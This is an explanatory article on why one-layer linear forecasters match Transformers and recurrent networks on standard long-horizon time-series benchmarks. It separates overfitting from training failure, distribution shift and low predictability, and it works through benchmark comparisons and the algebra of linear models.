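# Why simple linear models can match deep networks in time-series forecasting, and what this shows about overfitting

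## Forecasting with fixed weights and with weights computed from the data

Time-series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past values, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from the last two weeks' demand. Many of the oldest methods multiply each past value by a number, called a weight, and add up the results. More recently, researchers have turned to deep neural networks, chiefly recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, and Transformers, which use attention to compare the steps with one another. In 2022, Zeng, Chen and colleagues reported in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* that one-layer linear models forecast more accurately than the leading Transformers of the day on nine public datasets. In *TSMixer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) offer one explanation, which is that recurrent and attention networks tend to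 overfit, or fit noise, because they compute their weights from the data. Testing this explanation takes care, because at least three other problems can make a forecast inaccurate, and researchers often call those overfitting too.

### The task and the score

A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals. Most datasets in this field contain several parallel series, each called a channel (or variate). A forecasting model takes the most recent L values, called the lookback window, and estimates the next T values, where T is the horizon. With hourly data, L = 336 and T = 96, the model uses the last two weeks to forecast the next four days.

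Researchers divide each dataset by date. They fit the model on the earliest stretch (training), use the next to make choices such as when to stop training (validation), and score the model on the latest (test). For the electricity-transformer data that it introduced, *Informer* (2020) used 12 months for training, four for validation and four for testing. For most other datasets the usual ratio is 7:1:2, according to *Dateformer* (2022). Within each stretch the window slides forward one step at a time, so a year of hourly data, 8,760 steps, yields 8,329 pairs of a 336-step window and a 96-step target. Neighbouring pairs share nearly all their values, so there are far fewer than 8,329 independent examples.

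Researchers usually score forecasts by mean squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the true value, averaged over all steps, channels and windows. Before training, they standardise each channel by subtracting its mean over the training period and dividing by its standard deviation over that period, so that channels measured in large units don't dominate the score. On this scale, a model that always forecast the training mean would score about 1 if the test period had the same mean and spread as the training period, and possibly far more than 1 if it did not.

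### A linear forecaster

Chen and colleagues write the linear forecaster as

Y = AX + b

For one channel, X is the column of L past values, A is a table of weights with T rows and L columns, and b is a column of T constants. Row i of A produces the forecast for future step i:

ŷᵢ = Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢ_L x_L + bᵢ

With L = 336 and T = 96, the model has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights and 96 constants, but each row is a separate regression with only 336 weights and one constant. A row with a 1 in the position exactly one week before its target, and zeros elsewhere, predicts the value from one week earlier.

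The weights in A are fixed once training ends. They depend only on a value's position in the window, so the value from 24 hours before the end of the window gets the same weight on a quiet Sunday as in a heatwave. *TSMixer* calls such weights "time-step-dependent".

### Gates and attention

Recurrent and attention networks also have parameters that stay the same after training. But they compute the weight on each past value from the values themselves, so these weights change from window to window. Chen and colleagues call such weights "data-dependent".

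The most familiar recurrent network is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose equations Lim and Zohren (2020) set out in *Time Series Forecasting With Deep Learning*. It carries a memory c from step to step, along with an output state z. At step t it takes the new value and the previous output state, multiplies them by learned weights, adds a constant, and squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1. It does this with three different sets of learned weights to get three gates: an input gate i, a forget gate f and an output gate o. The memory then becomes

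cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · (new content)

where the new content comes from the same inputs through another squashing function. Finally, the output gate scales a squashed copy of the memory, which gives the new output state.

An old value's contribution to the memory is multiplied by the forget gate f at every later step. After ten steps with gates of 0.9, 35% of it remains. If one of the ten gates is 0.1 instead, about 4% remains. Each gate depends on the value that arrived at that step, so the weight on an old observation depends on every value that came after it.

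Attention reaches a similar result by another route. In the standard form, which Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) use in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, the network multiplies the representation of each time step, or of each short run of steps, by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Then:

1. It multiplies the query of one step with the key of every step and divides by the square root of the key's length. This gives one score per step.
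2. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum. The results are positive weights that add up to one.
3. It takes the average of the values with these weights.

A small example shows the difference between fixed weights and weights computed from the data. Each window has three numbers. The linear forecaster has the fixed weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and no constant. In the attention forecaster, the query, key and value all equal the number itself, and the forecast is the attention output at the last step. For the window (2, 0, 1), the attention scores are the last number times each number in turn, which gives 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A second window, (0, 2, 1), has the first two numbers swapped.

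| | Window (2, 0, 1) | Window (0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Linear forecast | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Attention weights | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 |
| Attention forecast | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The linear model gives the first position a weight of 0.5 in both windows, while attention gives it 0.67 in the first window and 0.09 in the second. Attention also produces the same forecast for both windows, although the events occur in a different order. Attention alone ignores order, so Transformers add a position code to each input. Zeng and colleagues argue that some information about order is still lost.

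Unlike the toy example, a real network can use both kinds of weight. PatchTST, the Transformer of Nie and colleagues, computes its attention weights from the data, then maps the attention outputs to the forecast with an ordinary linear layer, whose weights are fixed after training.

### Choices that vary along with the weights

Published comparisons rarely change the type of weights and nothing else. Three other design choices often change too.

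Forecasting models differ in how they cover the horizon. In direct forecasting, the model outputs all T future values at once, as the linear forecaster above does. In iterated forecasting, it predicts one step, treats the prediction as data, and repeats, so small errors compound. Suppose the true rule multiplies the series by 0.9 at each step and the fitted rule multiplies it by 0.95. The difference is slight after one step, but after twenty the true series has decayed to 12% of its starting value and the forecast only to 36%. Zeng and colleagues note that iterated forecasts have smaller variance than direct ones, and recommend them when the horizon is short and the one-step model is very accurate.

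Another is instance normalisation. The model subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, forecasts, and then reverses both operations on the output. The windows (100, 110, 120) and (200, 220, 240) both become (−1, 0, 1). If the forecast for the next step is 2, the reversal turns it into 130 for the first window and 260 for the second. *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) proposed RevIN, a version with an extra learnable rescaling, because the mean and variance of many series drift over time. In later tests in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026), the learnable rescaling made almost no difference.

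Models also differ in how they treat channels. A channel-independent model forecasts each channel from its own past only. In Zeng and colleagues' linear models and in PatchTST, all channels share one set of weights, so the weights are trained on examples from every channel. A channel-dependent model uses the past of all channels together, so with 862 channels and a 96-step window, a linear model has 82,752 inputs for each value it forecasts. Han, Ye and Zhan (2023) point out in *The Capacity and Robustness Trade-off* that the linear model in the 2022 comparison was channel-independent while the earlier Transformers were not, and they ask researchers to judge the training strategy and the architecture separately.

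### The standard datasets

Most of the evidence comes from nine public datasets. Zeng and colleagues list their sizes as follows, except for one interval.

| Dataset | What it records | Channels | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of electricity transformers in China, 2016–2018 | 7 | 17,420 | 1 hour |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same | 7 | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
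| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco Bay Area freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | Temperature, humidity and other readings in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange-Rate | Currencies of eight countries, 1990–2016 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | Influenza-like illness in the United States, 2002–2021 | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

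The exception is the interval of ETTm1 and ETTm2. Zeng and colleagues' table wrongly gives it as five minutes, and Han and colleagues' table repeats the error. *The Power of Architecture* (2025) gives 15 minutes, which must be right because ETTm1 and ETTm2 have 69,680 steps, four times the 17,420 of the hourly ETT datasets. The usual horizons are 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, or 24 to 60 steps for ILI. Because the intervals differ, a horizon of 96 steps is one day on ETTm1, four days on Traffic and more than three months on Exchange-Rate.

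The datasets also differ in size. If 70% of each goes to training, Traffic has about 10.6 million training values and ILI about 4,700. A large network could easily be too flexible for ILI but not for Traffic, so linear models may match deep networks for different reasons on different datasets.

### Four causes of a poor test score

People tend to use "overfitting" for at least four different situations in which a network does badly on the test period, and these call for different remedies.

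**Overfitting**, in the strict sense, means fitting noise in the training data. An overfitted model has a low error on the training windows but a higher error than a simpler model on new windows *from the same period*. More training data, or a penalty on large weights, should narrow the gap. Lim and Zohren name this risk as one of two reasons why machine learning had historically done poorly in forecasting competitions, where many series are short.

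Linear models are not immune. Garcia and Remy (2026), in *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, work with artificial data for which they know the best possible forecast. For ordinary least squares they derive the correlation between the fitted forecast and that best one:

C = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) · γ / (1 − γ))

Here ρ measures the strength of the signal, as the correlation between the best possible forecast and what actually happens, and γ is the number of inputs divided by the number of training time points. The set-up has 2,000 inputs and 2,500 time points, so γ = 0.8, and at ρ = 0.5 the formula gives a correlation of only 0.28. On a purely linear signal of the same strength, a Lasso regression reached 0.995. Lasso is also linear, but its penalty pushes many weights to zero, and here it pooled the examples of all ten series. One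 row of the forecaster described earlier has 336 inputs for 8,329 windows, so γ is about 0.04 and the formula gives 0.94. That figure is too high, because the formula assumes independent observations and the windows overlap, but it suggests why a linear forecaster with 32,256 weights need not overfit badly.

**Training failure** means that the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, does not find a good solution that the architecture could represent. The classic case is in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), where a 56-layer network had a higher error on the *training* images than a 20-layer one. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and letting the extra ones pass their input through unchanged. Training failure therefore shows up as a training error higher than that of a solution the model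 is known to be able to represent.

In forecasting, overfitting is harder to distinguish from a failure of optimisation. In *SAMformer*, Ilbert, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) generated data from a linear rule plus noise and trained a small Transformer that could represent the rule. Its validation error stayed well above that of least squares until they changed the training method. They conclude that attention is hard to train and that the result is "not due to overfitting", yet one of their captions describes the same result as "severe overfitting". The validation error alone is consistent with both descriptions. A high training error would mean that the optimiser got stuck, while a very low one would mean that the network fitted the noise, even though a better optimiser would have avoided it.

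**Distribution shift** is a change in a series' behaviour between the training and test periods. A model that suffers from it does well on held-out windows from the training period and badly on later ones. Simple statistics of the series also differ between the two periods. Han and colleagues found such differences on the standard datasets in autocorrelations, which measure how strongly a series resembles a copy of itself some number of steps earlier. The best weights of a linear forecaster depend on these autocorrelations, so distribution shift can affect the linear model too.

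Instance normalisation should correct much of the error that arises when only the level or scale of a series changes. Berthelier and colleagues trained PatchTST on electricity data and tested it on later dates and on customers absent from the training set. With a 168-step window and a 24-step horizon, the mean squared error, which was not computed on the standardised scale, was 23.55 under ordinary standardisation and 0.93 with RevIN. On traffic data, where levels differ less, RevIN raised the error from 6.51 to 7.30. No rescaling corrects for a change in the relation between past and future, where similar windows begin to lead to different outcomes.

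The last possibility is that the series has **little predictable content**. Shu and Lampos (2026), in *Model-agnostic predictability quantification of multivariable time series*, define predictability as the share of future variance that the lookback window explains:

P = 1 − (average variance of the future given the window) / (total variance of the future)

Both variances are sums over all steps of the horizon. P ranges from 0, where the past carries no information about the future, to 1, where the past determines it completely. At low P, good models of every kind should end up close to a naive forecast. Exchange rates show this pattern. At a 96-day horizon, Zeng and colleagues got an error of 0.081 by repeating the last value, and errors between 0.081 and 0.089 with three linear forecasters.

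P is unknown for real data because calculating it requires knowing the process that generated the series. Shu and Lampos estimate it by finding windows that resemble each other and checking whether the values that follow them move in similar directions. On artificial series with known P, the estimate had a correlation of 0.963 with the true value. *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (2025) describes a check that needs less computation and measures how concentrated a series is in a few regular cycles. A series spread evenly over all frequencies scores lowest.

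Low predictability sets a minimum error for every model, so it cannot by itself explain why one model does worse than another. It can make overfitting worse, though, because a larger share of the variation that a flexible model can fit is noise.

### The puzzle

The competing models differ greatly in size. For a 96-step input window and a 720-step horizon, Zeng and colleagues count 139,700 parameters in DLinear, a forecaster that adds the outputs of two linear maps, against 13.6 million in a plain Transformer and 20.7 million in FEDformer, the strongest Transformer in their comparison. Some large models contain a linear one as a special case. In the Transformer of Ilbert and colleagues, for example, attention adds a correction to the input before a final linear layer, so setting that correction to zero leaves a linear forecaster. Such a model can fit the training data at least as well as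 the linear one, and it can also represent patterns that no fixed set of weights can express. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) describes a debate based almost entirely on benchmark scores, with little direct study of what the networks compute internally. Those scores alone do not explain why a model with far more capacity would not forecast better.

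## Comparisons on the standard long-horizon datasets

### The 2022 result

Earlier papers had compared long-horizon Transformers only with iterated methods. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the Transformers owed much of their lead to direct forecasting rather than attention. As a control, they tested the simplest direct forecaster they could build, a single linear layer.

The comparison includes three linear models. Linear is a plain weighted sum of the values in the input window. DLinear splits the window into a trend (a 25-step moving average) and a remainder, and applies a separate linear layer to each. NLinear subtracts the window's last value before the linear layer and adds it back afterwards, which helps when the level of the series has shifted since training. The other models are five Transformers (LogTrans, Informer, Autoformer, Pyraformer and FEDformer) and a baseline called Repeat,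 which forecasts the last observed value for every future step. The table gives mean squared errors at a horizon of 96 steps, except for ILI, where the horizon is 24 weeks.

| Dataset | Linear | DLinear | NLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.274 | 1.588 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.719 | 2.723 |
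| Weather | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.182 | 0.217 | 0.266 | 0.300 | 0.259 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.082 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.081 |
| ILI | 1.947 | 2.215 | 1.683 | 3.228 | 3.483 | 5.764 | 6.587 |
| ETTh1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 0.449 | 0.865 | 1.295 |
| ETTh2 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.277 | 0.346 | 0.358 | 3.755 | 0.432 |
| ETTm1 | 0.308 | 0.299 | 0.306 | 0.379 | 0.505 | 0.672 | 1.214 |
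| ETTm2 | 0.168 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.203 | 0.255 | 0.365 | 0.266 |

At this horizon, LogTrans and Pyraformer did worse than FEDformer on all nine datasets, with the apparent exception of Pyraformer on ILI. Its listed mean squared error there is 1.420, which would beat every linear model. That figure must be a misprint, because the listed mean absolute error is 2.012, and a mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which is 4.05 here.

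Leaving that figure aside, the best linear model beat the best Transformer in all 36 combinations of dataset and horizon. The margin ranged from under 1% on ETTh1 at 96 steps to 48% on ILI at 24 weeks. This count slightly overstates the linear models' advantage, because the best of three linear models was chosen after the test scores were known. Plain Linear lost to FEDformer three times, on ETTh1 at 336 and 720 steps and on ETTh2 at 720. In the last case Linear's error was 0.698, against 0.463 for FEDformer, 0.588 for Repeat and 0.394 for NLinear. A linear model can evidently do badly when the level of a series shifts, and subtracting the last value, as NLinear does, corrects much of the problem.

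On Exchange-Rate, Repeat had a lower error than every Transformer at all four horizons. Its error was 45% below the best Transformer's at 96 days and 31% below at 720. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers fitted sudden, random changes in the training data and then forecast trends that did not occur. That would be overfitting in the strict sense. But their table contains only test errors, and a Transformer that had failed to learn to copy the last value would also have a higher test error than Repeat.

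### Unequal windows and copied scores

Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models an input window of 336 steps and the Transformers one of 96. Their reason was that linear models underfit with short windows, while Transformers tend to overfit with long ones. Of the five Transformers, they trained only Pyraformer themselves and copied the scores of the other four from the paper that introduced FEDformer.

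Later experiments allow an estimate of how much the longer window mattered. The next table compares FEDformer's copied scores with those of a linear model using each window, again at a horizon of 96. For ETTh1 and Exchange-Rate, the linear model is Linear, and its short-window scores come from a separate experiment by Zeng and colleagues. For the other datasets, it is DLinear, and its scores with a 96-step window come from *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2026).

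| Dataset | FEDformer, 96 steps | Linear model, 96 steps | Linear model, 336 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.140 |
| Traffic | 0.587 | 0.648 | 0.410 |
| Weather | 0.217 | 0.196 | 0.176 |
| ETTh1 | 0.376 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| Exchange-Rate | 0.148 | 0.084 | 0.082 |

With equal windows, the linear model loses on Traffic and ETTh1, roughly ties on Electricity, and stays ahead on Weather and Exchange-Rate. These scores come from different experiments, so the gap between 0.193 and 0.195 is not meaningful, but the drop from 0.648 to 0.410 on Traffic is. Road use follows a weekly cycle of 168 hours. A 96-hour window that ends on a Friday evening contains no weekend, while a 336-hour window always contains two weekends' worth of hours. FEDformer depended less on a long window because it also received the date and time of each step, which the linear models did not.

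On the two datasets with the most channels, the linear models' lead over the Transformers in 2022 came largely from using a longer input history. The comparison is still useful, because if the Transformers of the time could not make use of 336 steps, as Zeng and colleagues found when they varied the window, then a model that could was the better forecaster. But it does not show whether attention or some other part of those networks caused this limitation.

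### PatchTST and TSMixer

PatchTST, which Nie and colleagues introduced soon afterwards, showed that a Transformer could use a long window. It cuts each channel's window into short overlapping runs of steps, called patches, and attention compares patches instead of single steps. One version cuts a 512-step window into 64 patches of 16 steps each, so attention computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores instead of the 262,144 needed for single steps. PatchTST is also channel-independent and applies instance normalisation. It differed from FEDformer in all these ways at once, so we cannot tell from its success which change mattered.

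Chen and colleagues started with the linear model and added layers to build TSMixer, which has no attention or gates. It alternates between time mixing and feature mixing. Time mixing applies the same linear layer across the window for every channel, followed by a simple nonlinear function. Feature mixing applies the same small network across the channels at every time step. Shortcut connections add each layer's input to its output, so the model can bypass layers that do not help. A final linear layer, identical in form to the linear forecaster, maps the window to the horizon.

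The comparison covered seven of the nine datasets, leaving out Exchange-Rate and ILI. This time the window was 512 steps, the length Nie and colleagues had recommended. The scores for PatchTST and the older Transformers were again copies, taken from Nie and colleagues' paper.

| Dataset and horizon | Linear | TSMixer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 0.135 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.149 |
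| ETTh1, 96 | 0.368 | 0.361 | 0.370 |
| ETTh2, 96 | 0.297 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.795 | 0.445 | 0.379 |

Averaged over all datasets and horizons, TSMixer's error was 6.77% below Linear's and 1.53% above PatchTST's. Without ETTh2, its average lead over Linear falls to about 4%. Plain Linear had already done badly on ETTh2 in 2022, while NLinear's error there at 720 steps (0.394) is lower than TSMixer's (0.445). TSMixer used RevIN, which, like NLinear, corrects for changes in level, so much of its lead over Linear on ETTh2 probably comes from the normalisation rather than the extra layers.

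Chen and colleagues also tested a version without feature mixing, so that each forecast used one channel only. Its average error was 0.66% lower than that of the full TSMixer. Information from other channels apparently did not improve forecasts on these datasets, though it helped a good deal in their tests on retail data. The version without feature mixing, a stack of linear layers with simple nonlinear functions between them, came within about 1% of PatchTST, which was slightly ahead. This suggests that attention has no large advantage for this task, but also that it does not always lead to severe overfitting.

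Chen and colleagues tuned the dropout rate for TSMixer. Dropout sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero during training, which discourages the network from fitting noise. On ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1, the best rate at every horizon was 0.9, the highest they tried. So even a network with neither attention nor gates did best with very strong protection against overfitting.

### Tests under one protocol

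Scores copied from different papers are hard to compare fairly because each paper uses its own settings. Moretti and colleagues therefore trained ten models themselves, with a 96-step horizon and a 336-step window (except on Solar, a set of 10-minute power readings from 137 solar plants, where the window differed). They standardised the inputs, which included calendar features such as the time of day, and tuned the settings. Alongside published models, they ran plain versions of standard networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a stack of linear layers with nonlinear functions between them), a recurrent network, a convolutional network, a Transformer and a pyramid-shaped form of attention. The recurrent, convolutional and attention networks received the window in patches. The newest published model among the ten is TimeMixer, an MLP design from 2024 that processes the window at several resolutions.

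| Model | Electricity | Weather | Traffic | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, shared weights | 0.140 | 0.174 | 0.410 | 0.222 |
| Linear, own weights for each channel | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.426 | 0.223 |
| DLinear | 0.140 | 0.173 | 0.407 | 0.246 |
| MLP | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.376 | 0.194 |
| Recurrent network | 0.147 | 0.149 | 0.390 | 0.200 |
| Convolutional network | 0.130 | 0.148 | 0.364 | 0.193 |
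| Plain Transformer | 0.129 | 0.149 | 0.362 | 0.203 |
| Pyramidal attention | 0.129 | 0.148 | 0.365 | 0.189 |
| TimeMixer | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.373 | 0.199 |
| PatchTST | 0.125 | 0.148 | 0.345 | 0.197 |

The best network now beats the best linear model on three of the four datasets, by 7% on Electricity and about 15% on Traffic and Solar. On Weather, the linear model with separate weights for each channel has the lowest squared error of any model, though PatchTST has a lower mean absolute error (0.195 against 0.209). The channels in Weather record different things, so it makes sense that they need different weights. Separate weights made the linear model worse on Traffic, where the sensors all record the same thing.

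The plain networks are more informative than the published ones. Even the ordinary Transformer beats the shared-weight linear model on all four datasets, and the recurrent network beats it on three. So a network that computes its weights from the data does not necessarily lose to a linear model. But the MLP, which uses neither attention nor gates, does about as well as the Transformer. They tie on Electricity, the Transformer does better on Traffic, and the MLP does better on Solar.

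The gap between linear models and deep networks was smaller in a broader test. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) compared DLinear with PatchTST, TimeMixer and two newer Transformers, iTransformer and TimeXer, on 14 datasets. For each model and dataset, they searched over the window length, learning rate and network size, then trained the chosen version with three random seeds. Five equally good models would each have an average rank of 3. By mean squared error, DLinear's average rank was 3.21 and the others' were between 2.93 and 3.00. DLinear beat PatchTST on six of the 14 datasets and TimeXer on seven.

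They then added their own hybrid model and applied a Friedman test, which ranks the models on each dataset and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than expected from chance. The p-value was 0.95, so the test found no sign of a difference. This doesn't show that the models are equal, because with 14 datasets, one model must beat another on about 11 before a test of wins and losses reaches significance, and ranks don't reflect the size of each win. The 14 also didn't include Traffic, the dataset on which PatchTST had its largest lead over linear models in Moretti and colleagues' table. In the expanded version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the same team tested eight models, trained about 5,000 networks to find good settings, and again found that small changes in the set-up could alter the ranking.

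### How a new model comes to look best

By Brigato and colleagues' count, however, the papers introducing PatchTST, TimeMixer and TimeXer each reported that its new model had the lowest squared error in 81% to 94% of comparisons. These models cannot all be much better than one another, so Brigato and colleagues looked for experimental choices that could produce such results.

Tuning affects these comparisons. In one set of experiments, DLinear's error on Weather when forecasting 96 steps ahead was 0.198 with default settings and 0.168, or 15% lower, after a search that included the window length. Zeng and colleagues had warned that linear models underfit with short windows, but some later papers still gave every model a 96-step input window for fairness. This put the linear models at a disadvantage, whereas the unequal windows used in 2022 had favoured them.

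The choice of datasets also affects the results. iTransformer won 33% of the comparisons in its paper when the four ETT datasets were counted separately, and 71% when the researchers averaged them into one. In Brigato and colleagues' own results, iTransformer had by far the lowest average error over the 14 datasets, 0.57 against 0.80 for DLinear. Nearly all of that lead came from MotorImagery, a set of medical recordings. Without it, iTransformer averaged 0.48 and DLinear 0.51.

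The choice of horizons also changes which model ranks first. On six datasets, TimeXer ranked first when either the 96-step or the 192-step horizon was left out, iTransformer when 720 was left out, and DLinear when 336 was left out. DLinear's win is somewhat suspect, because the four averages imply that its error was higher at 336 steps than at 720, which is unusual, and leaving out 336 removes that weak result.

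### Which component deserves the credit

A fair ranking of whole models does not show why one wins. Moretti and colleagues changed single components to see how much each one mattered. In one experiment, they gave a shared-weight Transformer a few extra parameters for each channel. Its error fell from 0.151 to 0.136 on Electricity and from 0.177 to 0.153 on Weather, but rose from 0.392 to 0.417 on Traffic. The improvements on Electricity and Weather are far larger than most gaps between networks in the table above. Papers often leave unstated whether a model's channels share weights, and this detail is easy to get wrong. Moretti and colleagues cite the 2022 linear models as an example of separate weights for each channel, whereas Zeng and colleagues write that the channels share weights.

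Calendar features had a similar effect. With a 96-step window, they cut the plain Transformer's error on Traffic from 0.479 to 0.417 and DLinear's from 0.648 to 0.609. In a third experiment, the researchers replaced iTransformer's attention, which compares channels, with an ordinary feedforward layer that handles each channel alone. The error stayed about the same on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar. A reader of the original benchmark table would naturally have credited iTransformer's scores to its attention.

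In *TIMERECIPE*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) built more than 100 designs by combining instance normalisation, trend decomposition, five ways of presenting the window to the network, and three types of network (MLP, recurrent and Transformer). They ran over 10,000 experiments on 102 forecasting tasks and averaged the results over four seeds. On 92 of the tasks, at least one design beat the best existing model, and the average reduction in error was 5.4%. Part of this improvement is luck, because with so many designs, some are likely to suit a given test set by chance.

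The best designs differed between datasets. On the ETT data, they often fed patches to an MLP or a recurrent network. On Electricity, Transformers did best when each channel's whole window formed a single input. Researchers typically use this arrangement to apply attention across customers instead of time steps. Across all multichannel tasks, Transformers did relatively well where seasonal cycles were strong and channels correlated, and instance normalisation helped most where the data shifted.

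These patterns come from many statistical tests on a limited set of datasets, so some may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues used them to choose designs for new data. For one unemployment series, their three recommendations ranked about 5th, 14th and 70th among all the designs, while PatchTST, the best existing model, ranked about 25th. This suggests the patterns are somewhat useful for choosing designs, but not enough to rely on a single recommendation.

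### Random seeds, short test periods and daily cycles

A network's score also depends on chance, since training starts from random weights. In Moretti and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation over three random seeds was usually between 0.000 and 0.006. On Weather, the seven networks all scored between 0.147 and 0.149, with a standard deviation of up to 0.001, so these scores can't meaningfully rank them. PatchTST's lead over the linear models on Traffic is many times larger than the variation between seeds.

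Other results were much less stable. Brigato and colleagues trained TimeMixer three times on Exchange-Rate for each horizon. Its error averaged 33,705 across all runs and 1.40 across the best runs, compared with 0.78 and 0.76 for DLinear. At least one TimeMixer run had evidently failed to converge, which is a training failure and not overfitting. In *Unveiling the limitations of transformer models in time series forecasting* (2026), researchers at the Norwegian institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology varied both the starting weights and the division of the data. The Transformers generally did worse than the linear models of 2022, and their results varied significantly more. Reporting a single run, or the best of several, hides this variation.

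Varying how the data are split matters because extra seeds cannot make up for a short test period. With the usual 7:1:2 split, the Exchange-Rate test period lasts about 1,500 days, enough for only two non-overlapping 720-day forecasts. The Weather data cover a single year, so models train on January to mid-September and are tested on the last ten weeks. Scores from three seeds can agree closely on those ten weeks and still be a poor guide to how the model would do in spring.

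The datasets also resemble one another more than their subjects suggest. Brigato and colleagues set the patch length to match the strongest cycle in each dataset, which was one day for 11 of the 14. A forecaster that reproduces the daily and weekly cycles can therefore achieve most of the best model's reduction in error. On Electricity, Repeat has an error of 1.588 because it forecasts the last hour's demand for every hour of the day. The 2022 linear model removes 91% of that error, and PatchTST, in Moretti and colleagues' test, removes 92%. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) warns that competition over average errors on fixed datasets can turn the benchmark score into the goal of research. The extra percentage point may still be useful in practice. But a network could be much better than a linear model at forecasting irregular events and still score only slightly better on a dataset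 where those events are rare.

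## Linear forecasters compared, solved exactly and tuned

After Linear, DLinear and NLinear, later papers added RLinear, which is a linear layer with RevIN, and FITS, which works on frequencies instead of time steps. *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models* (Toner and Darlow, 2024) works out exactly which forecasts each of these models can produce and finds that the models hardly differ, although benchmark tables rank them as separate architectures.

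### Five models, three formulas

DLinear's trend is a moving average of the window x, and an average is a weighted sum, so we can write the trend as Dx, where D is a fixed table of weights. The remainder is then x − Dx. If the layer for the remainder has weights B and constants c, and the layer for the trend has weights C and constants d, the forecast is

B(x − Dx) + C(Dx) + c + d = (B − BD + CD)x + (c + d)

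The right-hand side is one table of weights times x, plus constants, so DLinear cannot produce any forecast that Linear cannot. DLinear can also reproduce any linear forecaster Ax + b, because the terms with D cancel when B = C = A, c = b and d = 0. Half of DLinear's 139,700 parameters in the size comparison above are therefore redundant.

FITS takes a Fourier transform of the window, which describes it as a sum of cycles. It applies a linear layer with complex weights to these cycles, then transforms the result back into a series of L + T steps, of which the last T are the forecast. Every stage is linear, so FITS is too. It can represent every linear forecaster if L ≥ T − 2, because its output consists of (L + T)/2 + 1 cycles and setting the T future values freely takes at least T cycles. All the settings in the original FITS paper satisfy this condition. The equivalence holds only without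 FITS's optional filter, which discards fast cycles. Toner and Darlow left the filter out because it made forecasts worse.

NLinear, which subtracts the window's last value x_L and later adds it back, is slightly different:

ŷᵢ = x_L + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − x_L) + bᵢ

When we collect the terms, each earlier value xⱼ keeps its weight Aᵢⱼ, and x_L gets 1 minus the sum of those weights, so the weights in every row sum to one. If every value in the window rises by 10, so does every forecast. Unlike plain Linear, NLinear can't set all its weights to zero and forecast the training mean for every input.

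RLinear subtracts the window's mean μ instead, and also divides by its standard deviation σ:

ŷᵢ = μ + σ · (Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − μ)/σ + bᵢ) = μ + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − μ) + bᵢσ

σ cancels in the weights, and because μ is an average of the window, the weights again sum to one. But σ does not cancel in the last term, so the constant added to the forecast grows with the spread of the window. Take the windows (100, 110, 120) and (200, 220, 240) from the earlier example, with standard deviations of 10 and 20. If bᵢ = 0.5, RLinear adds 5 to the first forecast and 10 to the second. RLinear is therefore not quite linear, because σ depends on the squares of the values, although its weights on past values are all fixed.

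| Models | Weights | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, DLinear, FITS | Any | b |
| NLinear | Each row sums to one | b |
| RLinear, FITS with instance normalisation | Each row sums to one | b times the window's σ |

With one channel, the linear layer can absorb RevIN's learnable rescaling, so the rescaling drops out of this algebra. That fits what Berthelier and colleagues found, which is that the rescaling made almost no difference. When several channels share weights but each has its own rescaling, it can give each channel a slightly different constant.

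### Solving for the weights

For a linear forecaster, the mean squared error on the training data is a convex function of the weights, which means that it has no false minima in which gradient descent could get stuck. There is also a formula for the minimum. If X has one row for each training window and Y has one row for each target, the best weights are

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY

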